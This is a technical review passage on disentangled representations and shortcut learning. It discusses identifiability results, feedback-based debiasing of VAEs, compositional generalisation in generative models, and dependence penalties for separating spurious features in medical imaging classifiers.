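
Orthogonality alone does not identify the factors. The position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by two coordinates along the sides, or by distance and angle from the centre, and both descriptions are orthogonal. But only the first allows every combination of values (factorised support), because the largest distances occur only towards the corners. Simon and colleagues prove that orthogonality and factorised support together identify the factors without labels, even if the factors are not independent, under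 technical conditions on smoothness and how the factors interact. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which places no restrictions on the mixing function.

They trained 720 normalising flows, which are invertible generative networks, on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Flows without the orthogonality penalty fitted the data just as well as those with it but did not recover the factors. Flows with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well when the factors were dependent. For dependent factors, the flow learned its prior instead of using a fixed independent one, which removes the conflict in Träuble and colleagues' proposition. The data satisfied both assumptions by design, so the results confirm the theory but do not show how often real images satisfy those assumptions.

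A further experiment helps explain why VAEs disentangle. The usual encoder has no covariances between latent variables, which pushes the decoder towards giving those variables orthogonal effects. When Simon and colleagues used a more flexible encoder but kept the independent prior, the DCI score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.18, so the prior was evidently not enough by itself.

In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) prove related results for several other definitions based on how factors act on the data. Whether factors meet these definitions does not depend on how often they occur together. Simon and colleagues' result, however, requires every combination of factors to be possible, so it would not cover a collection like Qata-COV19, where no source supplied both positive and negative X-rays.

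## Debiasing a generative model with a few labelled examples

Some training sets lack certain combinations of factors. In the coloured digits that Shao and colleagues used, every 3 might be red and every 7 blue. The data then contain no evidence that a blue 3 is possible, so a generative model can treat shape and colour as a single factor with ten values and still reproduce the data perfectly.

Such models misdraw digits in unfamiliar colours because their latent variables have no code for the new combinations. Given a blue 3, the encoder tends to map it to a familiar combination, and the decoder draws a red 3 or a blue 7.

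To remedy this, Shao and colleagues added a few images that break the correlation, along with information about what those images have in common.

### From separate factors to an unbiased model

Let p(S) be the distribution in which the factors vary independently, which is the one we want, and p′(S) the biased distribution of the training data. The method assumes that each factor on its own has the right distribution:

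p′(S_i) = p(S_i) for every i

For the digits, this means that each shape and each colour makes up the right share of the training images, and only the pairing is wrong. If 80% of the digits were red and we wanted 10%, separating colour from shape would not correct the share. The model would still draw red digits 80% of the time, though in all ten shapes.

Suppose training has produced latent variables Z_i = f_i(S_i), one for each factor, and a decoder that generates the right image for every combination of their values. Sampling each Z_i independently from the prior is the same as sampling each factor independently, so the generated images follow the unbiased distribution. With ten equally common shapes and ten equally common colours, each of the 100 combinations makes up 1% of the generated images, whereas ten of them make up 10% each of the training images.

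This argument holds only if both the latent variables and the decoder are right. The human feedback targets the latent variables. Nothing in the derivation ensures that the decoder can generate a combination absent from its training data, and this turns out to be the weaker part of the argument.

As Träuble and colleagues' result implies, the unbiased model also fits the training data worse. Spreading its probability over 100 combinations when only ten occur lowers the average log-probability per image by ln 10, or about 2.3, and the feedback has to outweigh that loss.

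### Pairs and two classifiers

For each factor to be separated, the method needs pairs of images that share its value while the other factors vary. A red 3 and a red 8 are such a pair for colour. The match-pairing loss, which comes from Shu and colleagues, penalises any difference between the two images in the latent variables reserved for that factor:

L_MP = E[(Z_i − Z_i′)²]

This pushes the colour variables to ignore shape, but variables that never change would also satisfy the constraint. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with an observation that is the product of two Gaussian factors, g = S₁ × S₂. A model can set Z₁ to zero for every observation and store the whole product in Z₂. Every pair that shares S₁ then has the same Z₁, and the decoder can still reconstruct the observation exactly, so the model appears to work perfectly although Z₁ contains no information.

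The example does not quite fit the method, which assumes that the factors can be recovered from the observation, because a product does not determine its factors (2 × 3 equals 1 × 6). But the same problem can arise with the pictures of squares, where a model could leave the background variable at zero and store both brightnesses in the remaining variables.

Labels for some of the images rule this out. Two classifiers learn alongside the VAE. One predicts the factor from its own latent variables, and the other predicts the same factor from all the rest:

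L_CL = λ₂R(S_i, Z_i) − λ₃R′(S_i, Z_rest)

R and R′ are the classifiers' cross-entropy losses. With ten equally common shapes, a classifier that can only guess has a loss of 2.3, and a perfect one has a loss of zero. The VAE therefore does best when the first classifier is perfect and the second can only guess. The second classifier keeps learning to predict the factor as well as it can, so it plays much the same role as the discriminator in Funke and colleagues' method.

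The total loss is

L = −ELBO + Σ_i (λ₁L_MP + L_CL)

where the ELBO is the ordinary VAE objective, and the other terms apply only to images with the necessary feedback.

That restriction matters for the second classifier for the same reason that conditional independence works better than full independence. In the original training images, colour predicts shape, so the penalty would remove colour information from the colour variables. Among images that share one colour and differ in shape, the penalty removes only shape information.

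### What the proofs establish

Shao and colleagues prove two properties of a model that reaches the lowest possible classification loss against classifiers that can represent any function.

First, Z_i is not empty. If the first classifier reaches its lowest possible loss, it can predict S_i from Z_i, so Z_i must depend on S_i.

The second proof concerns restrictiveness, which requires that changing S_i alone leaves the other latent variables unchanged. Suppose the other variables contained information about S_i. Some classifier could then predict S_i from them better than by guessing, so the loss would not be at its minimum, which contradicts the assumption.

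The second argument shows that the other variables are statistically independent of S_i, which is weaker than restrictiveness. The coloured dot in a round dish is a counterexample. An encoder could record the colour correctly in Z_i but store the dot's position after turning the dish by the colour's angle. The turned positions are still spread evenly over the dish, so no classifier can predict the colour from them. The decoder can turn the dish back, and pairs with the same colour have the same Z_i. Every feedback loss is at its minimum, yet changing the colour of a dot also changes its position variables.

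Pairs of images that differ only in colour would reveal this fault if the loss also required their position variables to agree. The feedback in the experiments did include images that differed only in the target factor. But the match-pairing term, as written, compares only the latent variables reserved for a target factor, so it would not compare the position variables unless position were also a target.

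The experiments also departed from the assumption about the classifiers, because both were linear. A linear classifier can completely miss information in the latent variables. Suppose the label and one latent variable are each +1 or −1, the variable is random, and a second latent variable equals the first times the label. Multiplying the two variables gives the label exactly, but a linear classifier can't get a lower cross-entropy than guessing. Shao and colleagues acknowledge the change and rely on their measurements to show that linear classifiers are good enough.

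### Three datasets with one colour per shape

In each training set, every shape had exactly one colour. The test images paired the same shapes and colours differently.

| Dataset | Training images | Factors to separate | Training images used for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 10 shapes, 10 colours | 600 |
| Coloured dSprites (flat shapes) | 10,000 | 3 shapes, 3 colours | 1,000 |
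| 3D Shapes (objects in a room) | 10,000 | 4 object shapes, 4 object colours | 1,000 |

For the digits, the method's main illustration arranges shapes and colours in a 10 × 10 grid. The training images cover the ten cells on the diagonal, and the feedback covers the first row and the last column. That row and column contain 19 cells, two of which are also on the diagonal, so the model saw 27 of the 100 combinations. A program simulated the human feedback by taking the images in the last column and making versions in which one factor stayed fixed while the others varied, or the reverse.

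This pattern of feedback becomes more attractive as factors are added. Six factors with ten values each have a million combinations, but varying one factor at a time from a single starting combination takes only 55 of them.

Shao and colleagues compared their VAE with β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE, Ada-GVAE and a version of their own model that used pairs but no labels, training each from eight random starting points. The baselines often gave digits and flat shapes the colour that went with the shape in training. On 3D Shapes, they usually got the object's colour right but drew the shape that went with that colour in training. The corrected model made far fewer mistakes of this kind. It also drew plausible versions of all 100 coloured digits by combining the shape code of one image with the colour code of another.

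The corrected model also scored better on DCI and the other disentanglement metrics across the three datasets, and on the digits it reached a perfect FactorVAE score in all eight runs. Shao and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the latent variables of the original images, which had one colour per shape, and tested them on the new pairings. With the corrected model, accuracy reached 100% in the best runs. A classifier that receives only the shape variables cannot use colour if those variables contain no colour information, even when shape and colour are completely confounded in its training data.

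#### How much of this is due to the method

The largest gap in the comparison is the lack of an ordinary VAE trained on the same extra images, repeated often enough to affect training. Three of the four published methods use only images, whereas the corrected model also had labels and images of new combinations. A VAE given those extra images might have performed closer to the corrected model. The version without labels shows what the labels add, but no comparison separates the effect of the losses from that of the added images.

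Some of the scoring also favoured the new model. For that model, the mutual information gap compares the whole block of variables reserved for a factor with the variables outside the block, but for the baselines it compares the best single variable with the second best. A baseline that spread colour cleanly over two variables would therefore score lower, though the new model could spread it over four without penalty. The baselines ran with three fixed settings on each dataset, while Shao and colleagues chose their own model's settings by looking at its reconstructions.

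The simulated feedback was also exact, because a program can easily recolour a digit without changing anything else in the picture. The same feedback for chest X-rays would require images that share a disease and differ in scanner, with no other systematic difference between them. Collecting such images is much harder than labelling existing ones.

Even so, the digit results are good evidence that a few images can teach a model a distinction that 60,000 others leave ambiguous. The extra images covered only 17 new combinations of shape and colour, and the model could then separate the two in most of the other combinations.

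### Unseen combinations are hard even with perfect codes

The scores and the classifiers test the encoder. The evidence that the decoder can generate new combinations consists of sample pictures. Other researchers got worse results when they tested decoders more systematically.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether VAEs could reconstruct combinations of factors left out of their training data, using dSprites and 3D Shapes. In the easy version, they removed one narrow combination of all the factors, such as small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner. Nearly identical images remained in the training set, and all the models succeeded. In the harder version, they removed every image with a certain combination of two factors, such as all squares in the right half of the picture. The training set still contained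 squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

All the models failed the harder test, and neither the more disentangled nor the entangled ones did better overall. The more disentangled models typically drew another shape they had seen at that position, while the entangled models drew a blob in the right place.

Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values as input. Even with these perfectly disentangled codes, the decoder still failed to draw the missing combinations. So perfect latent variables do not guarantee that the decoder meets the condition in Shao and colleagues' derivation.

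A task designed to encourage recombination did not help either. The model had to change one property of an image to match a second image, for example by keeping the position and copying the shape. Its average error, measured as negative log-likelihood, was 36.6 in training and 13.7 on the narrow range of missing combinations. With the wider missing range, the error rose from 50.1 in training to 346.1 on the missing combinations.

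The two sets of results conflict most directly on 3D Shapes. Montero and colleagues' models could not draw oblongs in the hues that were absent from oblongs in the training data, but Shao and colleagues report plausible reconstructions of new shapes and colours. The size of the grid may explain part of this conflict. If the feedback followed the same row-and-column pattern as for the digits, it covered seven of the 16 combinations, including one or two of the four test combinations. This can't explain the results on the digits, but colouring a digit changes the same pixels for every colour, which is probably one of the easiest kinds of recombination.

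Encoders also struggle to generalize. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches to predict the factors of an image, holding out certain combinations, intermediate values or extreme values. Performance fell on all the datasets, most clearly on MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot arm. For factor values outside the training range, the models usually predicted values closer to the training average.

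3D Shapes was a partial exception. Its floor, walls and object are always in about the same place, so an encoder can read most of the colours from fixed spots in the picture. Success on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of success on images with less regular layouts.

Higher disentanglement scores went with better predictions in this study (a correlation of 0.63), but the disentanglement methods still did worse than ordinary supervised networks. Schott and colleagues also tried a representation that was perfectly disentangled on the test images, and a predictor trained on it made almost no errors. This fits with Montero and colleagues' result, because a predictor only has to read each factor from its own variable, while a decoder has to draw the factors together. It also shows that the learned encoders fail by not keeping the factors separate on the test images. The theorems that guarantee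 disentanglement apply to the training distribution, and an encoder that separates the factors there may mix them on a new combination.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the contribution of disentanglement as an open debate and cites work in which models with suitable representations still failed because of memorisation and spurious features. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites later experiments by Montero's group, in which highly disentangled models failed when the factors interacted. For example, rotation and shape interact because rotating a square changes its outline, while rotating a circle does not.

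### Feedback on prototypes

Pairs tell a model what two images share, but they don't show the person what the model has learned. Stammer, Memmel and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Disentanglement*, made the representation itself easier to inspect. Their network has a numbered set of slots for each property, such as six slots for colour. Each slot holds a prototype, which is a learned vector that should come to stand for one value, such as blue. The network works as follows:

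1. An encoder turns the image into an ordinary latent representation.
2. A separate small network for each property extracts the part about that property.
3. The model compares this part with the prototypes in the property's slots. As training proceeds, it is forced to choose a single slot more and more decisively.
4. For a pair of images known to share a property, the model swaps their codes for that property.
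5. The decoder reconstructs both images from the resulting codes.

If two blue objects swap colour codes and both reconstructions still have to be right, the code can only contain what the two have in common. Different shades of blue therefore end up in one slot. The swap replaces the match-pairing loss, so reconstruction error is the only training loss.

Each test image showed one flat object with one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of two sizes. Simple classifiers predicted the object's properties from each model's codes, and the results were averaged over five runs.

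| Model | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, no supervision | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| VAE with the same pairs | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Prototype network before feedback | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Prototype network after feedback | 100% | 100% |

Swapping was essential. When Stammer and colleagues averaged the two codes instead, accuracy fell to about 69%, with very large differences between runs.

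The person can look at the images assigned to a slot, or at the decoder's picture of its prototype, and respond with a rule such as "never use this slot" or "use that slot for these images". In two runs, circles and pentagons shared a slot, and a rule moved the pentagons to an empty one. The classifiers were almost perfect even before this correction, evidently because they could tell the two shapes apart from small differences in the codes. But a person looking at the slots would have seen one concept instead of two, so classifier accuracy understates what the feedback achieved.

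These users were also simulated. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the network could learn to leave a confounding feature out of its slots, but they did not test this on confounded data. If every blue object in the collection were a square, any pair that shared the colour blue would also share a shape, so swapping codes could not separate colour from shape. The prototypes make a mistake easier to describe, but someone still has to supply the images needed to resolve it.

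### Correlated attributes in diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced VAEs for generating images, and they have the same problem. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that text-to-image models often fail when a prompt's combination of concepts conflicts with correlations in their training data. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) suggests that spurious correlations learned from limited data may also cause inconsistent images, such as hands with six fingers.

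*CoInD* measured the effect on coloured digits with known labels. The researchers asked for a digit and a colour, then used classifiers to check whether the image had both. There are two ways to make the request. The model can receive both attributes at once. Or it can compute one adjustment for the digit and another for the colour, and add them together at each step of removing noise. Adding is correct only if the model treats the two attributes as independent. *CoInD* trains for this with the penalty

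‖s(digit, colour) − s(digit) − s(colour) + s(nothing)‖²

where s is the direction in which the model would change the noisy image, given the attributes in brackets. The penalty is zero when asking for both attributes has the same effect as adding the separate adjustments.

| Combinations in the training data | Both attributes at once | Adjustments added | Adjustments added, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
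| All, equally often | 99.98% | 98.15% | 99.99% |
| All, but unequally often | 99.98% | 86.10% | 99.95% |
| Only some (tested on the others) | 33.14% | 7.40% | 52.38% |

When every combination occurs at least sometimes, the ordinary model handles direct requests well, and the penalty corrects its errors on added ones. The serious failures occur when combinations are missing, where the penalty helps a great deal but still leaves almost half the images wrong.

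*CoInD* assumes that every combination in the training data has a neighbour that differs in just one attribute. The fully correlated digits break this rule, because changing only the colour of a red 3 always produces an unseen combination. Shao and colleagues satisfied it by adding one row and one column of combinations. *CoInD* tested a similar arrangement on 3D Shapes, training only on the combinations along the axes from one corner of the grid. Its penalty raised accuracy on the unseen combinations from 51.6% to 91.1%. This is better quantitative evidence for using this pattern of data than the VAE's pictures. But *CoInD* needs attribute labels throughout training, whereas the VAE's losses need feedback on only a small part of the data.

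The gain was much smaller on photographs of faces. The training set had smiling women and unsmiling men and women, but no smiling men. When asked directly for a smiling man, the ordinary model succeeded 2.5% of the time and *CoInD* 8.6%. With added adjustments, *CoInD* did slightly worse than the ordinary model on this measure (8.8% against 10.6%), though its pictures were more realistic. Turning up the smile adjustment made the smiles easier to detect. The face results are a useful check on the digit results because a smile changes the whole face and has to be drawn differently on different people.

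#### Reweighting a model that already exists

If the training data contain the rare combinations, a simpler correction is to give them more weight. Each example's weight is the probability of its combination if the attributes were independent, divided by its actual probability. In the pictures of squares, a common combination has a weight of 0.25 / 0.49, or about 0.5, and a rare one has a weight of 0.25 / 0.01 = 25.

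Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, apply such weights by fine-tuning an existing diffusion model, which avoids training a new one. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that was added to an example. If e is the existing model's prediction and ε the true noise, the new target is

e + ηw(ε − e)

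where w is the weight and η a step size. With η and w both equal to 1, this is ordinary training. A larger weight pushes the prediction further towards, or past, the true noise.

On a difficult synthetic dataset, fine-tuning reduced the median distance between generated and true samples for rare combinations from 4.79 to 3.66. Training from scratch with the weights did about as well, at 3.77, but needed 100 to 200 passes through the data, compared with 40 extra passes for fine-tuning. On an easier dataset, the original model was already good and neither method changed the results much.

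Sakurai and Yamanishi's proof that the error falls requires ηw to stay below 2, and they set η to 1 and capped the weights at 1.9. For the squares, this cap would cut the weight of a rare picture from 25 to 1.9, so a rare picture would count about four times as much as a common one instead of 49 times. A smaller η would allow the full weights but make the steps smaller. The weights were not responsible for the whole gain, since the distance on the difficult dataset still fell from 4.57 to 4.23 in a separate comparison with random weights between 0 and 1.9.

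The method assumes that every combination has some chance of occurring, so it can't correct the fully correlated digits, where a blue 3 would need an infinite weight. Sakurai and Yamanishi tested it on synthetic data, tables and numerical representations of text, and left images to future work.

### Classifying with a generative model

A generative model can show Clever Hans behaviour, but it may be less prone to it than an ordinary classifier. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) trained models of p(x | y), the distribution of inputs x for each label y, and classified a new input by choosing the label that maximised p(x | y)p(y). With a diffusion model, this involves adding noise to the image, removing it once under each label, and choosing the label that gives the smallest error. For text, a language model computes the probability of the whole passage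 given each label.

They tested this on five benchmarks without using any labels for the spurious features to train or select a model. All models started from random weights. In the table, the harder test is the worst group or data from a new source, depending on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training: usual test | Ordinary training: harder test | Generative: usual test | Generative: harder test |
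|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative model's gain on Waterbirds is large. On CelebA, balancing the two classes alone brought an ordinary classifier to 68.9% worst-group accuracy, so the generative model's lead there is negligible. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was better, but it scored 11 points lower on the usual test.

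Li and colleagues explain the advantage by what each model has to learn. Once an ordinary classifier can get the majority examples right from the background, those examples have almost no further effect on its weights. A generative model still has to learn the bird because it is part of the image. Consistent with this, the ordinary classifier's gradients on majority examples in CivilComments soon vanished, while the generative model's did not. Training an ordinary classifier to learn p(x) as well, by generating text as a side task, did not improve its worst-group accuracy, which was 35.4% with the side task and 35.7% without it.

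A small linear example shows when the approach should work. The core feature is Gaussian with mean +1 or −1, depending on the label, and standard deviation σ. The spurious feature is B times the label in 90% of cases and −B times the label in the rest. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier, models each class as a Gaussian. When the features are independent within a class, it weights each feature by the difference between its class means, divided by its within-class variance.

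With σ = 0.15, the core feature's weight is 2 / 0.0225, or about 89. The spurious feature has a mean difference of 1.6B and a variance of 0.36B², so its weight is about 4.4 / B. Multiplying this weight by the feature's size, B, gives a contribution of about 4.4. Size therefore cancels out, whereas in gradient descent it counts twice. The core feature far outweighs the spurious one, and the classifier is right on practically every minority example.

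With σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight falls to 5.6. The classifier is then correct on a minority example only if the core feature is above 0.8 in the direction of the label. This happens about 63% of the time, whereas a classifier using the core feature alone would be correct 95% of the time. So a generative classifier gives the most weight to whichever feature is most consistent within each class, which helps only if that is the core feature. In experiments that also included many noisy inputs, Li and colleagues found that the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression at σ = 0.6, in both the usual test and the minority groups.

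The method also needs training examples that break the spurious correlation. If every 3 in the training data is red, colour and shape identify a 3 equally well, and the model has no basis for deciding whether a blue 3 is closer to a red 3 or to a blue 7. The method also requires a lot of computation, because a diffusion model has to process each image many times for every possible label. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation impractically high at present.

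## Splitting a classifier's representation into task and spurious parts

Researchers can avoid the cost of generating images by training an ordinary classifier that stores the spurious feature in one part of its latent representation and predicts the label from the other. Müller and Berens describe the basic procedure:

1. An encoder turns an image into a latent representation with two parts, z₁ and z₂.
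2. One linear classifier predicts the label y₁ from z₁, and another predicts the spurious feature y₂ from z₂.
3. A penalty D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other.
4. Training minimises the classification losses and the penalty together:

L = ½ [CE(y₁, C₁(z₁)) + CE(y₂, C₂(z₂))] + λD(z₁, z₂)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, C₁ and C₂ are the classifiers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the training images need labels for the spurious feature, because the prediction uses only z₁.

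The penalty is necessary because the spurious feature helps to predict the label in training, so giving that feature its own part of the representation does not remove it from z₁.

### Four penalties

Distance correlation compares the distances between images in the two parts. For a batch of N images, we compute the distance between every pair of images in z₁ and centre the resulting table, so that each row and column averages zero. This gives A, and the same steps for z₂ give B. Then

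dCov(z₁, z₂) = √(Σ_ij A_ij B_ij / N²)

D = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √(dCov(z₁, z₁) × dCov(z₂, z₂))

The result is high when images that are far apart in one part tend to be far apart in the other. With unlimited data, it is zero only if the parts are independent, so it also detects nonlinear dependence.

The mutual information neural estimator (MINE) uses a second network, T, which scores pairs of latent parts:

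D = max over T of E_real[T(z₁, z₂)] − ln E_shuffled[e^T(z₁, z₂)]

The two parts come from the same image in a real pair and from different images in a shuffled pair. If the parts are independent, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution and the maximum over T is zero. Any particular T gives a value at or below the true mutual information, so the encoder can lower the estimate by producing parts whose dependence T fails to detect. Funke and colleagues point out that minimising such a lower bound is not guaranteed to reduce the mutual information. T therefore has to stay accurate as the encoder changes, and Müller and Berens trained it on several batches for each encoder update.

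The adversarial method does not split the representation. Two classifiers use the same representation z, and the loss is

L = CE(y₁, C₁(z)) − λCE(y₂, C₂(z))

The adversary C₂ learns to predict the spurious feature, while the encoder learns to make C₂ fail. A gradient reversal layer between the two lets one round of gradient descent train both. The layer passes the representation to C₂ unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient going back to the encoder.

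The fourth penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Müller and Berens give it as

D = mean k(z₁, z₁′) + mean k(z₂, z₂′) − 2 × mean k(z₁, z₂′)

where the prime marks another image and k is a similarity that is high for nearby points and low for distant ones. This formula tests whether z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, which is a different question from whether they depend on each other. If the two parts are identical for every image, the three means are practically equal and D is zero, although the dependence could not be stronger. Two independent parts with different ranges get a positive penalty. Training can therefore satisfy this penalty by making the parts alike.

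Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, apply the same discrepancy in a way that does measure dependence, by comparing the distribution of representations for images with the spurious feature to the distribution for images without it. The discrepancy is zero when the two distributions match, which means the representation is independent of the feature.

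### Digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans

In February 2026, Müller and Berens compared all four penalties with ordinary training and with rebalancing, on three datasets:

- **Handwritten digits:** the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the spurious feature is thin or thick strokes.
- **Chest X-rays:** the task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the spurious feature is the patient's sex.
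- **Retinal scans:** the task is to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The spurious feature is an artificial filter that suppresses a narrow band of image detail.

They selected training images so that the label and the spurious feature were each evenly split and matched in 95% of the images. For each method, they divided these images into five folds and trained five models, each with a different fold held out for validation. No patient appeared in both the training and validation data. Each part of the latent representation had only two numbers.

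The three test sets were the dataset's original one, a balanced one with no correlation, and an inverted one with the 95% correlation reversed. The first number in each cell below is the AUROC on the inverted test set, in per cent. This is the same measure as the AUC in the earlier lung tests, and guessing scores 50. The second number is a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy at predicting the spurious feature from the task part on balanced images, where 50% is ideal. For the adversarial method, the task part is the whole representation.

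| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 / 80 | 46 / 85 | 74 / 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 / 84 | 84 / 67 | 90 / 80 |
| Adversarial | 96 / 59 | 64 / 69 | 93 / 76 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 96 / 55 | 72 / 61 | 92 / 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 64 | 49 / 76 | 88 / 77 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 / 52 | 85 / 54 | 98 / 55 |
| Mutual information | 98 / 48 | 85 / 52 | 97 / 53 |
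| Mutual information, rebalanced | 97 / 52 | 84 / 50 | 97 / 54 |
| MMD | 91 / 72 | 49 / 82 | 82 / 88 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 97 / 98 | 77 / 60 | 93 / 96 |

Much of this would not have shown up on the original test sets. With ordinary training, the classifier scored 99 on the original retinal scans, none of which had the filter, but 92 on the balanced scans and 74 on the inverted ones. On the X-rays, it scored 79 on the original set, 79 on the balanced set and 46 on the inverted set. With rebalancing, the X-ray scores were 88, 88 and 84.

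Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with a distance correlation penalty, but the evidence that adding the penalty raises accuracy is weak. The combination beat rebalancing alone by only one point on the digits and X-rays, and the X-ray scores varied by 4 or 5 points between folds. Its 8-point lead on the retinal scans is more convincing, although the scores for rebalancing alone varied by 9 points and the spurious feature was artificial.

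The evidence that the penalty separates the features is much stronger. With rebalancing alone, the task part still revealed the patient's sex in 67% of cases and stroke thickness in 84%, more than with ordinary training. Adding the distance correlation penalty lowered these figures to 54% and 52%.

A classifier can do well on an inverted test while its representation still contains the spurious feature, because its final layer can ignore that feature. The feature still matters if someone later trains a new classifier on the same representation with correlated data. *BiasFlow* (2026) warns that high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that the underlying network is invariant. In its experiments, the network beneath a Group DRO classifier supported a worst-group accuracy of 40.7%, compared with 64.1% when training also penalised the representation.

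The MMD results are consistent with the flaw in its formula. When MMD was combined with rebalancing, the spurious feature could be predicted almost perfectly from the task part on the digits and retinal scans. The spurious part also predicted drusen with 80% accuracy, up from 54% with rebalancing alone. Making the two parts alike would have both effects, but Müller and Berens suggest instead that the kernel is sensitive to how the features are distributed. The X-rays don't fit the pattern, since the spurious feature could be predicted from the task part with only 60% accuracy.

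#### Correlation strength and computing time

Müller and Berens also varied the correlation in training and kept the inverted test the same. On the digits, no method clearly improved on ordinary training until the label and stroke thickness matched in more than 85% of cases. At 95%, most methods gained 5 to 10 points. At 98%, rebalancing, mutual information and the rebalanced version of distance correlation gained 25 to 30, but distance correlation alone gained only about 10. On the retinal scans, gains began around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods helped at 70 to 85%, so the threshold at which correction becomes worthwhile depends on the dataset.

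The methods that separated the features best differed greatly in cost. These are the minutes each took to converge on one graphics card:

| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Mutual information | 501 | 52 | 76 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 103 | 23 | 63 |

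### Why distance correlation failed alone on the X-rays

Distance correlation scored 49 on the inverted X-rays by itself and 85 on rebalanced data, where rebalancing alone scored 84. A likely reason is the conflict that Funke and colleagues identified between unconditional independence and correlated training data. Suppose z₁ takes one value for each label and z₂ one value for each sex, so that the separation is perfect. If label and sex match in 95% of images, the distance correlation between the parts is 0.9, so the penalty counts against a perfect separation. After rebalancing, the same two parts have a distance correlation of zero, and the conflict disappears. (Requiring only conditional independence is another way to avoid it.)

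This explanation is an inference, since Müller and Berens report that the combination helps but did not test why. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) offer some support in an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, where they also tested models on X-rays with the same correlation as the training data.

| Training | Same correlation | Inverted |
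|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 45.8 |
| Distance correlation | 98.3 | 53.4 |
| Adversarial | 95.5 | 67.4 |
| Mutual information | 93.8 | 87.7 |

Rebalancing scored 79.8 on the inverted X-rays. The distance correlation penalty barely changed the classifier's score on correlated data, so the classification loss apparently outweighed it. Both studies chose models by their loss on correlated validation data, which could favour this outcome.

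The explanation does not account for the success of mutual information alone, which penalises the same unconditional dependence and so should face the same conflict. The penalty also cannot have made the parts independent on the training data. In the 2026 study, the task part predicted effusion with 80% accuracy and the other part predicted sex with 90%. If these rates held in training and the errors were unrelated, the two sets of predictions would still have had a correlation of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.43. Perhaps T failed to detect the dependence that came through the labels but detected the rest, or perhaps the much longer training helped. Neither study separates these possibilities.

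Makar and colleagues derived a similar combination from theory. They give each example the same weight that Sakurai and Yamanishi used for diffusion models, and show that using the penalty without these weights biases the model. The weights alone would be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data the result depends heavily on a few rare images. The penalty reduces the resulting variability.

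### A fooled adversary

Correlated data cause the same conflict for adversarial training. If the representation reveals the label perfectly, an adversary that guesses the matching spurious feature will be right 95% of the time. Its cross-entropy is 0.20, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. To reduce the adversary to chance, the encoder would have to discard information about the label. This may explain why adversarial training on the X-rays deteriorated when the correlation exceeded 90% but remained stable with rebalancing. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) makes the same point about correlated features and shows adversarial training failing to remove a spurious concept completely.

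A feature can remain in the representation even when the adversary performs at chance, as Gerigk and colleagues found with robot policies. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers until the adversary could only guess the writer's demographic group. A new classifier trained on the finished representations still predicted the group substantially better than chance. The result held across several tasks, attributes and datasets.

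*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that attributes were still recoverable after adversarial training, although stronger training usually made them harder to recover. According to the paper, the adversary may be too weak, or the attribute may correlate with the target.

The type of classifier used for the check matters too. *TEMPER* (2026) tested LEACE, a method for erasing a concept, on representations of faces. After the erasure, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a small neural network's accuracy went from 95.8% to 96.0%. Müller and Berens's nearest-neighbour check avoids both problems because it is nonlinear and separate from the training.

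### When rebalancing is not enough

Rebalancing needs some examples that break the correlation, and *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) notes that training sets often contain none. According to the same paper, splitting the representation often requires labels for the spurious feature and assumes that the core and spurious features can be separated, which is rarely true.

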